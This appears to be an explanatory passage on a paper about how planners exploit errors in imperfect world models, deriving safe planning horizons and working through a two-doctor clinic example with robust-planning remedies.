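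This is the model exploitation that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines. Like reward hacking, it is essentially unavoidable when a planner can choose among all randomized policies. Restricting the planner to a short list of policies protects less against model exploitation than against reward hacking. The paper gives a counterexample showing that the conditions that guarantee a useful unhackable proxy on such a list do not guarantee a useful unexploitable model.

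Any exploitable pair of models can be recast as a hackable pair of rewards in one of the two environments, but the reverse does not hold. If one reward function rewards only action A and another rewards only action B, whatever the state, they rank the policies "always A" and "always B" in opposite orders. But no error in the model could reverse either ranking, because the returns do not depend on which states follow.

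Tiny reversals may not matter to a planner, so the paper calls two models ε-exploitable only if some policy beats another by more than ε under the first model and loses to it by more than ε under the second. It then derives a safe horizon, the furthest ahead a planner can look without risking such a reversal. The horizon is h = 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 steps for γ = 0.9 and 100 steps for γ = 0.99. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and δ is the model's largest error in the probability of any set of next states, over all states and actions.

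The formula follows in three steps.

1. Suppose two policies are reversed by more than ε each way. Adding the two gaps shows that the two policies' returns differ between the models by more than 2ε in total. At least one policy's return must therefore differ by more than ε.
2. The return of a policy differs most if one model keeps it in a state with reward 1 forever, while the other gives it a chance δ at each step of falling into a state with reward 0 and staying there. The returns are then h and h/(1 + δ(h − 1)).
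3. Setting the difference between these returns equal to ε and solving for h gives

H = [ (1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ) ] / 2.

A reversal cannot exceed ε if the planner's horizon is at most H. With δ = 0.01 and ε = 1, H is 11 steps. The two returns in the second step are then 11 and 11/1.1 = 10, which differ by exactly 1. The paper also gives a simpler but slightly stricter rule, that a horizon below √(ε/δ), or 10 steps in this example, is safe.

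For a fixed tolerance, a horizon ten times as long requires a model about a hundred times as accurate. With ε = 1, a horizon of 101 steps needs δ = 0.0001. Learning a probability near one half to within 0.01 takes about 10,000 observations at 95 percent confidence, and learning it to within 0.0001 takes about 100 million. A planner without other information would need about 100 million observations for every state and action. If the tolerated reversal can grow in proportion to the horizon, 101 steps need only δ = 0.001, which takes about a million observations.

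These are worst-case figures, and a planner may do well with a much less accurate model if the model's errors do not affect the policies that matter. Good average predictions do not guarantee safety, because δ is the largest error anywhere. The most direct way to detect a harmful error is to run the chosen policy on a small scale and compare its actual return with the predicted one. A shortfall shows that the model is wrong about this policy. Even if the returns match, the model may underestimate the return of a better policy that nobody has tried.

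Shortening the horizon is one fix, but it can change which policy is best. The two-state clinic is an example, with a penalty of 4 for each hour that the second doctor works. The chance of clearing a crowded room was 1 in the old model and is 1/9 in the new one, so δ is 8/9. Rewards range over 10 points, from −12 to −2. To rule out reversals of more than 10 points, the planner can look only about two hours ahead. The table compares returns over the original ten-hour horizon and a two-hour one.

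| | One doctor, either model | Two doctors, old model | Two doctors, new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten hours (γ = 0.9) | −80 | −66 | −90 |
| Two hours (γ = 0.5) | −16 | −18 | −22.8 |

With the shorter horizon, both models favour one doctor, so the reversal is gone. But if the old model is still right, two doctors are better over ten hours. A planner who looks only two hours ahead misses this because the second doctor's cost comes immediately and most of the benefit comes later.

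The planner can instead keep the long horizon and assume bad outcomes for uncertain transitions. The paper cites MOReL, which treats highly uncertain transitions as leading to a state the process cannot leave, and robust planning methods, which optimize the return under the worst model within a stated range. Robust planning protects only against errors within that range, as with the rewards of known correlation studied by Liu and colleagues. If the range includes a 1/9 chance of clearing the room, the robust plan is again to use one doctor. The manager can test whether that is too cautious by calling in the second doctor for a few crowded hours, at a loss of 4 points an hour, and recording how often the room clears.
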